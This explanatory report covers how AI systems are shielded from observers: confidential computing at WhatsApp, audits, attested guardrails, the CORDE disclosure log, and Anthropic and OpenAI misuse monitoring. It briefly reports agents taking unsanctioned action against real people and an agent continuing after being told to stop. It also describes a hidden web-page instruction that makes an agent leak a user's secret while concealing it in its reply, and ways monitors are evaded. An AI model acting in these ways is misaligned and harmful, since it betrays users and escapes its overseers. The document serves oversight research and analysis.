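# Whether AI Systems Can Be Shielded from Outside Observation, and What That Means for Overseeing Many Systems at Once

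## What can be observed in an AI system, and by whom

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input, usually text, into an output. With a chatbot, the input is a person's question and the output is the answer. Companies now also connect models to tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems, and let them act over many steps with little human direction. A model used this way is called an agent. Several agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment make up a multi-agent deployment, whether one company runs them all or many companies run one each.

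Shielding is any arrangement or property that keeps a given observer from seeing what an AI system does or why. There are good reasons for much of it. Patients do not want strangers reading what they told a medical chatbot, and a company does not want rivals copying its model. But shielding that keeps out strangers and rivals usually keeps out inspectors too, and the practical problem is how much oversight inspectors can still carry out.

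### Oversight before, during and after use

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. An overseer therefore needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. An operator who can monitor a system but can't shut it off is responsible for preventing harm without having the power to prevent it. An off switch alone is little better. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, a kill switch that trips on certain events works only if somebody foresaw and specified those events.

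The work also happens at different times. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) divides it into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating after an incident. An audit is a structured examination of a system by someone who does not run it. Auditors can find a dangerous ability before anyone is exposed to it, but they cannot anticipate everything customers will later do with the model, such as connecting it to new tools.

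Monitoring catches behaviour as it happens, when there is still time to stop it. But the monitor has to decide immediately, so monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on a particular action, better than slow or subtle harms. Investigators have more time and can combine evidence from several sources, but they depend on the records someone kept. The system may still be running while they examine its past actions.

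A shielded system can permit one kind of observation and rule out another. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that real-time monitoring does not require storing a record. A filter can block a harmful request without saving it, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves an investigator very little to examine a month later.

### The observers and their access

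A user sees what she typed and the system's reply. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use (such as a bank with an AI adviser on its website), can also see the standing instructions it wrote for the model, the documents it lets the model search and the log of tools the model called. The provider, the company that supplies the model, holds the weights and the training data and can examine the computation. An outside auditor sees what the provider agrees to show. A regulator sees what the law lets it demand, often only after something has gone wrong. The public can read published documents and see whatever people happen to notice.

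Once agents start to act, two more parties can observe them. The owner of a website or service that an agent uses sees the requests it receives, and the cloud company that rents out the computers sees how heavily those computers are used.

Researchers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box" to describe how much of a model an observer can see. With black-box access, an observer can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also uses the term "outside-the-box" for material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data, and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can have access to either this material or the model's internals without the other.

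The meaning of "grey-box" is less settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for a deployer's view, which includes logs, prompts and tool records but not weights. If a company promises an auditor grey-box access, the auditor should ask which of these it means.

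Even black-box access, the weakest view of an AI system, is useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, which a company's description does not. A hypothetical from Dehghantanha and Homayoun shows the limits of this access. In it, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

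The provider can examine the data used for fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) and link the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can use its logs to show that a suspect document in its own files does not reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator sees little more than the outputs, so it can establish that the harm was systematic but cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what somebody fed the model. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model, so the version that caused the harm may no longer be available to test. These grades of confidence were stipulated rather than measured, but each party can indeed rule out only the causes it has the records to check.

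### What there is to see

The easiest parts of an AI system to observe are its input and output text. The input includes the user's question, and the software usually adds the deployer's instructions and any documents it has retrieved. Unless someone logs this combined text, it usually disappears after the request. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is declining to do it.

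Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes each word. Only someone with access to the running model can capture them, and the hardware may overwrite them before the request finishes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering them afterwards as mostly an aspiration, so somebody has to install tools to record them beforehand.

An agent's actions are easier to observe because they involve somebody else's system. When an agent books a flight, its operator and the airline can each keep a record. When agents exchange messages, either the sender or the recipient can store them. Actions also leave traces in the environment, such as changed files, payments and network traffic, which an observer can detect without access to the model. On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during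 a routine test of hacking ability. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the investigation that followed found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Monitoring computing power is the crudest way to observe AI systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could spot very large deployments of agents by the resources they use. This would reveal a deployment's scale and perhaps the customer's identity, but little about its purpose. It would also miss anyone running a modest number of agents on their own hardware with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

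Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it decays, from chip memory to training data. They find that the short-lived evidence survives only if somebody set up recording in advance. The durable evidence often explains the most about causes, but the provider usually holds it, while a deployer or an outsider is often the first to notice the harm.

### Four ways of being hidden

Encryption and isolation shield a system in the most literal sense. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Isolation can also protect data while a computer is processing it, by keeping it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose contents even the operator cannot read. An overseer who wants access to the shielded data generally has to arrange it when the system is built or ask someone who already has it.

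Under commercial or state secrecy, someone can observe the system but declines to share what they see. Charnock and colleagues list what companies fear from letting evaluators in: theft of the weights, leaks of design details, and the staff time needed to host them. States also withhold information for their own reasons. The European Union's AI Act sets up a central register of high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that entries for several categories, including law enforcement and migration, are kept from the public. A contract, a court or a new statute can give outsiders access to information that is merely kept secret, but not to information protected by good encryption.

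A court cannot compel someone to explain a computation that nobody understands. A provider may have every weight and activation and still be unable to explain why the model acted as it did. Reasoning text makes a model's behavior easier to explain, for as long as models write it. Latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers and is never put into words, would make that behavior harder to explain again, for the provider as much as for anyone else.

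Records can also be open and legible but too numerous to review. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. But he also notes that developers can design agents to log their own activity in detail, which human employees rarely do. More logging helps only if a person, or more likely other software, reviews the logs.

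Some patterns appear only across many records. One agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but a vast number doing so at once could bring down a market. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that the consequential failures of deployed AI tend to be spread across models, tools, operators and institutions. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time could approve them all and still miss such a failure.

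In all four cases, calling a system opaque is incomplete without saying to whom, because shielding is always relative to an observer. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the companies that develop the most advanced future systems to use them internally first. The provider could then observe such a system through every channel while outsiders did not know it existed. An encrypted chatbot can do the reverse, letting the user read everything while the company that runs the service can read nothing.

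### A purchase between two agents

Buying and selling between companies is a natural place for AI agents to meet. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that L'Oréal already uses AI in negotiating sourcing deals for cosmetic ingredients. In April 2025, Google published A2A, a set of rules for delegating work from one agent to another. Google's *Getting Started with Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* teaches programmers to use it through an example with a purchasing agent and a set of remote seller agents. A year after A2A's release, the Linux Foundation, which hosted the project at the time, reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that A2A was in production use in supply chains, among other fields.

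The A2A protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a client gets an Agent Card (a file stating what the agent can do and how to reach it), a task identifier, a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed", and whatever the other agent sends back. It does not get that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,000 steel brackets and instructs its purchasing agent to pay no more than €2.40 apiece. The agent fetches a supplier's card and sends a request. The supplier's agent opens a task, checks stock and costs in its own systems, asks whether delivery a week later would be acceptable, and returns a quote of €2.39, which is suspiciously close to the limit.

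| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its own instructions, its agent's log, the messages in both directions, the quote | The supplier's instructions, costs and lowest acceptable price |
| Supplier | Its own instructions, its agent's log, the same messages | The €2.40 limit, unless the purchasing agent revealed it |
| Each side's model provider | Text entering and leaving its own customer's agent, if it keeps any; the internals of its own model | The other agent, except through the messages it sent |
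| Payment company | Who paid whom, how much and when | The negotiation |
| Competition regulator | Nothing at first; later, the records it can obtain | Whatever nobody recorded |
| Public | The supplier's Agent Card, if it is openly posted | The deal |

The manufacturer can check its own log to see whether its purchasing agent disclosed the limit in a message. If so, it has found the leak. If not, the price may be a coincidence, or the supplier's agent may have estimated the limit from earlier orders, and the manufacturer would need the supplier's records to tell which. A single provider supplying both models would come closest to a full view, but it might have promised each customer not to keep the text, and it would not know what the two purchasing managers had agreed by telephone.

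A regulator worried about price-fixing has a harder task, because it needs to compare thousands of such deals. Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as a warning sign, but collecting even basic data across companies would require new mechanisms. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) reports that only the client of an A2A task can see that task's status, and that none of the agent protocols it compares gives a third party a live view of all the agents at work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) concludes that production use will need fuller audit trails than A2A alone guarantees.

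The same four questions are useful in a case like this, an encrypted chatbot, or a market crash: what was hidden, from whom, what remained visible, and what could anyone still do? For the brackets, the supplier's reasons were hidden from the manufacturer and from the manufacturer's model provider, while the messages and the price remained visible. The manufacturer could still refuse the quote, ask a second supplier, or require log-keeping in the next contract. A regulator with the legal power to do so could demand both companies' records and compare them.

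## WhatsApp's private AI processing, which its operator cannot read

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them. But few phones can run a large AI model, so a user who wants eighty unread messages summarised normally has to send them to a server, where the company running it can read them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a system called Private Processing to avoid this. The model runs in a trusted execution environment on a computer Meta supplies. If it works as intended, Meta cannot see the data it processes.

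Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) outlined the system. In May 2026 the company launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its AI assistant. It was the first large-scale user-facing feature to use the system, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. In September Meta extended the system to its AI glasses. The glasses have to retain data for longer, so Meta stores the data encrypted under a key that only the user's device supplies, as Pogorelec reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026).

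An analysis from the Cross-Border Data Forum calls this protection architectural rather than contractual. Meta says it has given up the ability to read chats, which is a stronger claim than a promise not to read them, which a company could break. The claim is also more fragile, because a single flaw in the hardware or software could restore that ability.

### One request, step by step

*Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last revised in October 2026, describes what happens when, for example, a woman asks for a summary of eighty unread messages in a family group.

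Her phone has already collected anonymous credentials from Meta, which are tokens showing that the holder is a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. Collecting them ahead of time makes it harder for Meta to match the person who fetched a token with the request that later uses it. The phone then contacts Meta through a relay run by the network company Fastly. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request, and Meta's gateway receives the request without the address. The companies' contract forbids them from pooling what they know. As long as they comply, Meta cannot pick out one person and steer her messages to a machine it has tampered with.

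The gateway chooses a machine, and the phone sends it a random number with a request for a remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine is running. Software inside the trusted execution environment creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the AMD processor signs a report that binds the random number, the public key and a "measurement". The measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and changes if anyone alters a single byte.

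The phone checks the signature against an AMD root key stored in the app. It also checks that the processor's firmware is recent enough and that Cloudflare, another outside company, has entered the measurement in a log. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection. Nobody has received any of the messages by this point, even in encrypted form.

If the checks succeed, the phone opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the trusted execution environment. Meta's gateway and load balancers carry the traffic but cannot decrypt it. Inside the environment, a coordinating program checks the attestation of another protected machine in the same way, then passes the messages to a language model running there. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host system never receives, and Meta has disabled remote login, so its engineers cannot read the messages while the model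 processes them.

Other models in the system can classify the messages or check the summary. Meta designed the traffic between these models so that the company cannot guess a classifier's verdict from the amount of data sent. A safety filter could therefore block a reply without Meta knowing.

The summary comes back encrypted, and only the phone and the protected machine can decrypt it. The server keeps nothing from a request after answering it, so in a longer chat with the assistant, the phone has to resend the whole history with every question.

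The rest of the family had no say in this. End-to-end encryption cannot control what happens to a message after it arrives on someone's phone, as Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They find AI features less worrying when the computation stays on the phone. WhatsApp has a chat setting that stops members from using the messages for AI features, but someone has to turn it on.

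### What stays visible

Some information about the traffic remains visible despite encryption. Fastly can see which internet address sends a request, when, and roughly how much data it contains. Meta can see how many requests arrive and when. The length of the model's output is also visible because it isn't padded to a standard size. Outside auditors flagged this, but Meta did not change it, saying that a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about people the attacker could not identify.

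In the design that the auditors examined in 2025, requests went through Fastly. Some features now send their traffic directly to Meta once the gateway has chosen a machine, and Meta may then also see the user's IP address.

Web search is the largest exception. When a reply requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets the user read every query or turn search off. A question about a drug's side effects may still reveal the drug's name to Meta and the search company.

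Meta also receives figures on processor load, memory use and GPU temperature, along with log lines of types it has approved in advance. Engineers can tell from these that a service is failing, but often not why. Pogorelec notes that the protections limit how engineers can diagnose faults.

The fullest record of a conversation is on the user's phone. WhatsApp can produce a report listing the messages sent, the response and the attestation details, though the feature is off by default. Anyone investigating a harmful answer would have to ask the user for that report, because Meta has no transcript.

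### The Trail of Bits audit

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and running machines. They assumed the attacker was a Meta insider who could physically reach the servers, but they did not attempt any physical tampering. They also did not review the software at Fastly and Cloudflare or the chip makers' firmware.

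They found no sign that user data reached Meta during processing or stayed on the servers afterwards. They did find 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Eleven concerned cryptography, six concerned exposed data, and six concerned data the system accepted without proper checks.

Several of the most serious flaws undermined attestation, the check the phone relies on. The protected machines loaded some configuration data that the measurement did not cover, so a malicious insider could have changed a machine's behaviour while phones still saw the correct fingerprint. The phone also accepted, without verification, the firmware's report of which security updates it had. Nothing tied an attestation report to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have kept presenting its old report. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private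 Inference*, Trail of Bits treats these as gaps in implementation rather than faults in the basic idea, and expects other companies to repeat them.

Meta now measures or strictly validates that configuration data, checks the update level against a certificate signed by AMD, and includes the phone's random number in each report. It also had Fastly distribute certain keys so that Meta could not identify a user by giving them a unique key. Meta fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity.

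Trail of Bits also writes that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. Both findings concern what outsiders can verify. Meta now logs the identities of the processors it uses, but this does not prove that nobody tampered with a chip before it went into service. Outsiders also still cannot rebuild the server software from public source code and confirm that they get the same fingerprint.

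A second firm, NCC Group, examined the message-summary service at about the same time and published its findings in *Public Report* (2025). According to heise online's *Writing Help*, that audit found 21 weaknesses, bringing the total for the two audits to 49.

### What users still have to trust

Users must first trust AMD and NVIDIA, because the rest of the system depends on their signatures. Meta's threat model excludes attacks in which a chip maker colludes. AMD's protection also doesn't cover advanced physical attacks, which matters because Meta, the company the design is meant to lock out, owns the building. When a model needs several of the NVIDIA H100 GPUs that Meta uses, data travels between them unencrypted. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

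Users also have to trust code that few of them will read. Meta says it will release the server programs to eligible researchers, though it may hold some back, typically for up to 90 days, while a security fix is under embargo. It shows the models and their standing instructions only to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Other researchers can confirm that a machine is running the model Meta logged, but they cannot test that model outside the app. Cloudflare's log is a simple list that Cloudflare alone maintains, and it lacks the cryptographic structure that would let anyone detect a rewritten entry. Meta responds that cheating would require both companies to take part.

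Meta releases a new base system about once a week, but the Trail of Bits audit covers the system as of early 2025, with a short review of the fixes made that spring. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app, which performs all the checks on Meta's servers. A careless or malicious update to the app could weaken those checks. The same is true of WhatsApp's ordinary encryption, and researchers can at least reverse-engineer the app.

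### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on the same server with the protection on and off. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are newer than the H100 and can encrypt the links between GPUs.

| Job | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
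| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| One GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Eight GPUs, training a model | 10–13% |

Much of the slowdown comes from hand-offs of work from the main processor to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. One small model needed about 185 hand-offs per step of text generation, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured slowdown was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software that bundles the hand-offs avoids most of this delay. The high figure for unmodified software has a related cause. The protection stops the program from copying out one result while the GPU works on the next.

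Encrypting the traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It used 10 to 18% of the bandwidth, a loss that matters most in training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly.

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting a protected machine. Still, a well-run service seems to lose only a few per cent of its speed, so the slowdown is a weak excuse for a provider refusing to offer this kind of privacy or to prove to an overseer what it is running.

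### Proving that a safeguard is running

A phone uses attestation to confirm that the server is running approved software that will keep its messages private. An overseer could use attestation to confirm that a particular safety program is running, which is the idea behind attested guardrails.

Suppose a regulator tests a filter that stops a medical chatbot from recommending dangerous doses, approves it and records its fingerprint. The provider builds the filter into the trusted execution environment so that every answer must pass through it before leaving. The regulator can then connect at random times and check that the fingerprint matches, without reading any patient's questions. The same method would work for an approved model or a logging program. Meta already has most of the parts, since it runs a model that checks summaries on its own protected machine and sends fingerprints of its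 models to Cloudflare, but no regulator has tested them.

The provider could still send some patients' data to other machines without a filter, and random checks might miss this. To rule it out, every patient's app would have to require the fingerprint before sending anything, as WhatsApp does.

Proposals for hardware-enabled guarantees would put a secure processor on the AI chip. The processor would enforce a rule, such as a cap on how many chips may join one training run, and sign a statement that the chip had complied. A foreign government could then verify compliance without seeing the model or the data. Current chips can do a little of this. According to Asad and Grunseid, an NVIDIA GPU in protected mode releases its session keys only after it passes attestation.

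But under a treaty between rival states, the chip's owner is the party likely to cheat, and it has unlimited time alone with the hardware. Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident protection for Meta's servers and custody records for each processor. A treaty would need at least those safeguards.

A more general objection is that attestation identifies the code that is running but does not prove that the code is safe. The WhatsApp audit found, for example, that phones would have accepted valid reports from machines that an insider had subverted. The problem is worse for AI models. A fingerprint can show that a model's weights are the same ones an auditor tested, but nobody can tell from the weights how the model will respond to an input the auditor never tried. Relying on attestation therefore means relying on the auditor's judgement, including any mistakes in it, for machines the auditor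 will never visit.

### CORDE, a log of everything that leaves

Agents make confinement harder because they have to send requests to outside services to be useful, and any request can contain private information. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORDE, a system built on the rule "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's input stays inside the trusted execution environment unless the system first records, in a log the user can read, its exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason for sending it.

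The agent runs in one trusted execution environment and the log in another. Before the agent sends a request, its software submits a record to the log and waits for the log to confirm that it has stored the record. The log numbers each user's records consecutively. When a user asks for her records, the log signs the latest number together with a random number her software has just supplied. If the latest number is 40, she checks that she has records 1 to 40 and that the signatures are valid.

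The provider might try to keep two logs, writing to one and showing her the other. To prevent this, each log has its own signing key, and her software checks which log the agent is using before it sends any data.

If a user's retrieval succeeds, it is guaranteed to include a matching record for every earlier disclosure of her data. The provider can make retrieval fail by deleting or withholding stored records, but she then gets an error instead of a shorter list that looks complete.

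Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the system with a made-up secret. A user tells an agent the secret, asks it not to pass it on, and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction, which the agent follows, sending the secret to an outside address. Its reply mentions only the opening hours. CORDE's log shows the user exactly what was sent and where, though it did not prevent the leak. The user reports the problem without revealing the secret. A second agent then reads the saved conversation inside the protected environment, traces the leak to the web page, and sends the provider a report that omits the secret, so the provider learns what went wrong without seeing the conversation. CORDE logs that report too.

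The speed test used 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. The comparison system was already running in a trusted execution environment, so this increase is in addition to the overhead in the table above. The percentage is small partly because the agent was slow. Each task involved about 19 outgoing requests, and logging took about 43 milliseconds per request, or 0.8 seconds in total. An agent that finished the same task in 15 seconds would take about 5% longer with the log. All 13,402 requests that arrived at the simulated apps matched a record in the log.

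CORDE's guarantee depends on the hardware working as the chip makers say and on somebody reviewing the code. An automated check covers the agent's own logic but not the software that runs the model, which is trusted without such a check. The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or what recipients do with the data. It also depends on the provider caring about being caught, because the provider could record a disclosure in a form that only it can decipher, and the user would see an entry she could not understand. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider would avoid leaving such evidence, which seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose, but less so for one under secret orders from a government.

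### When a safeguard becomes surveillance

A filter that reads every message and reports some of them is a surveillance tool, even if it was built for something else. A filter that looks for fraud could be made to look for political organising just by changing its instructions. Under Meta's present rules for what it publishes, the log would record that the model or its instructions had changed, but an ordinary user could not find out what the filter now looked for. Limiting what the filter reports helps only partly. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for example, releases only predefined safety signals, but Shiina and colleagues note that repeated reviews could still add up to a larger disclosure.

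A log like CORDE's would let people see every report about themselves, which would make a change of purpose much harder to hide. But a fraudster would also see the reports about him. To investigate him without his knowledge, a provider would have to delay or withhold his records, and users would then have to trust it not to do the same with anyone else's.

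## How Anthropic and OpenAI watch for misuse in data they do not hold

Banks, hospitals and law firms that buy access to AI models often ask for zero data retention, a simpler protection than the one WhatsApp built. The provider promises not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. The provider's computers still have to read the text to answer, so this protection depends on a contract, whereas WhatsApp's depends mainly on hardware.

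The promise not to keep customers' data has limits. OpenAI offers it only to approved customers, and its developer documentation excludes several services from it, including one for running agents. Text sent to an outside tool falls under the tool owner's rules. Encrypted working data from a prompt can stay on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload for repeated use until the customer deletes them, even if the agreement says it won't keep other data.

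In 2026 the two companies disagreed over whether even this limited promise was safe to make for their most capable models.

### Why providers want to see more than one request

OpenAI's existing filters for zero-retention customers check each request on its own, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). But some harmful projects look harmless when each request is viewed separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but together the questions may point to a planned attack.

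Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes other cases. A person whose request was refused may send hundreds of slightly different versions, hoping one gets through. Someone may also spread a spying or extortion campaign over many ordinary-looking tasks. A thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password looks like that employee until someone compares the new activity with the old.

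An agent can also make mistakes that are visible only in a longer record. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Each further step might look competent to a filter that doesn't have the instruction in its input.

To compare requests, software has to keep some information about the earlier ones. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's plans. He thinks the technique is sound because security teams have worked from derived indicators for a generation. The hard part, he says, is verifying it. The companies disagreed about who should hold the retained information and who may read it.

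### From the 30-day rule to logs held by customers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule applied even to organisations with zero-retention agreements, and to those using the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

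By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the retained text. Automated systems scan it, and if they flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

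Many customers objected, for reasons Anthropic describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A firm that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Legal privilege and financial regulation also restrict who may see certain documents, and would usually exclude an Anthropic reviewer. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run the verified version on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the test's private questions.

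In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the retention rule and that it could lose sales if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's stored requests and sends OpenAI only a short description of the type of risk. OpenAI already kept logs for up to 30 days for business customers who lacked special approval, so the disagreement was limited to customers who had negotiated stricter terms.

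At the start of September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic still runs the monitoring software, but the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. According to the DeepLearning.AI comparison, the logs must be kept for the same 30 days, but the technology news site The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies.

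Anthropic also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until the new system was ready. Filters still check each of these customers' requests as it arrives, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored history it described as essential weeks earlier. It may have judged these customers to be low-risk, responded to commercial pressure, or both.

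OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to that paper. Anthropic's system reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under it, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November.

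### One pattern under three arrangements

The table compares the arrangements for a business customer. The OpenAI column describes the version for customers with zero data retention.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
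| Who holds the keys | The party storing the text; eligible customers can manage their own | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| What software reads it | Anthropic's monitoring systems | Anthropic's monitoring systems | OpenAI's monitoring systems |
| What reaches the provider's staff | Flags and, through logged access, the text | No text; flags go to the customer | The category and severity of an alert |
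| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on any penalty |
| How a customer appeals | The published rule sets out no special route | Its own staff can dismiss a false alarm; Anthropic has announced no separate route | It can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text |
| Main exceptions | Flagged or legally required text stays longer | Consumer plans are outside the scheme | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for staff to review; consumer plans are outside the scheme |

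Suppose an account at an insurance company follows the pattern in Houze's example. On Monday its user asks about weaknesses in a widely used payroll program. On Thursday the user asks how remote access to the program works. The following week the user asks what security software tends to detect, and the filter passes this request as it did the other two.

Under 30-day retention, Anthropic's software compares the three conversations and flags them. An approved reviewer reads the text and may find that the user mentioned an authorised security test or named a company other than the insurer. The reviewer can learn a lot about the conversations this way, but very little about the user.

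Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the same kind of software examines the log in the insurer's cloud account, and the flag goes to the insurer's security team. The team can ask the employee what she was doing and, unlike Anthropic, can check whether she was on holiday that week. If she was, somebody has probably stolen her password, and the team can cancel it within minutes.

That depends on someone reading the alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review alerts. A large bank already has people doing this work, but a forty-person company may have only one administrator, who also handles other IT work.

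Private Safety Processing would give the insurer a full alert as well. OpenAI would learn the alert's type and severity and which customer's account had triggered it, and could restrict the account without reading the conversations. If the insurer thought this was a mistake, it could send OpenAI the conversations and the contract for the security test.

### What an outsider can check

Both companies emphasise that their employees cannot see the text. The DeepLearning.AI comparison argues that this does not mean their systems cannot see it. Monitoring software has to decrypt a log to scan it, wherever the log is stored. A customer who holds the key can keep the text from employees and from thieves who copy the encrypted files, but has to let the provider's software decrypt it for the monitoring to work.

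A customer that stores the log in its own account can set its cloud service to record each time the monitoring software opens a file, and it can withdraw access. It cannot tell from those records what the software did with the text afterwards, or whether the alert sent to the provider contained only a category. It also cannot tell whether the provider kept another copy when the model first processed the request.

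Remote attestation, which WhatsApp uses to check Meta's servers, could narrow this gap by showing customers which monitoring program is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such tools can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because a detector has to change as attackers change, and each change gives the customer a new program to assess.

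People who are not customers can check less. When the DeepLearning.AI comparison appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed its criteria for identifying cyberattacks. Publishing them in full would help attackers evade detection, but an auditor could examine the criteria in confidence, as outside reviewers did for parts of WhatsApp's system.

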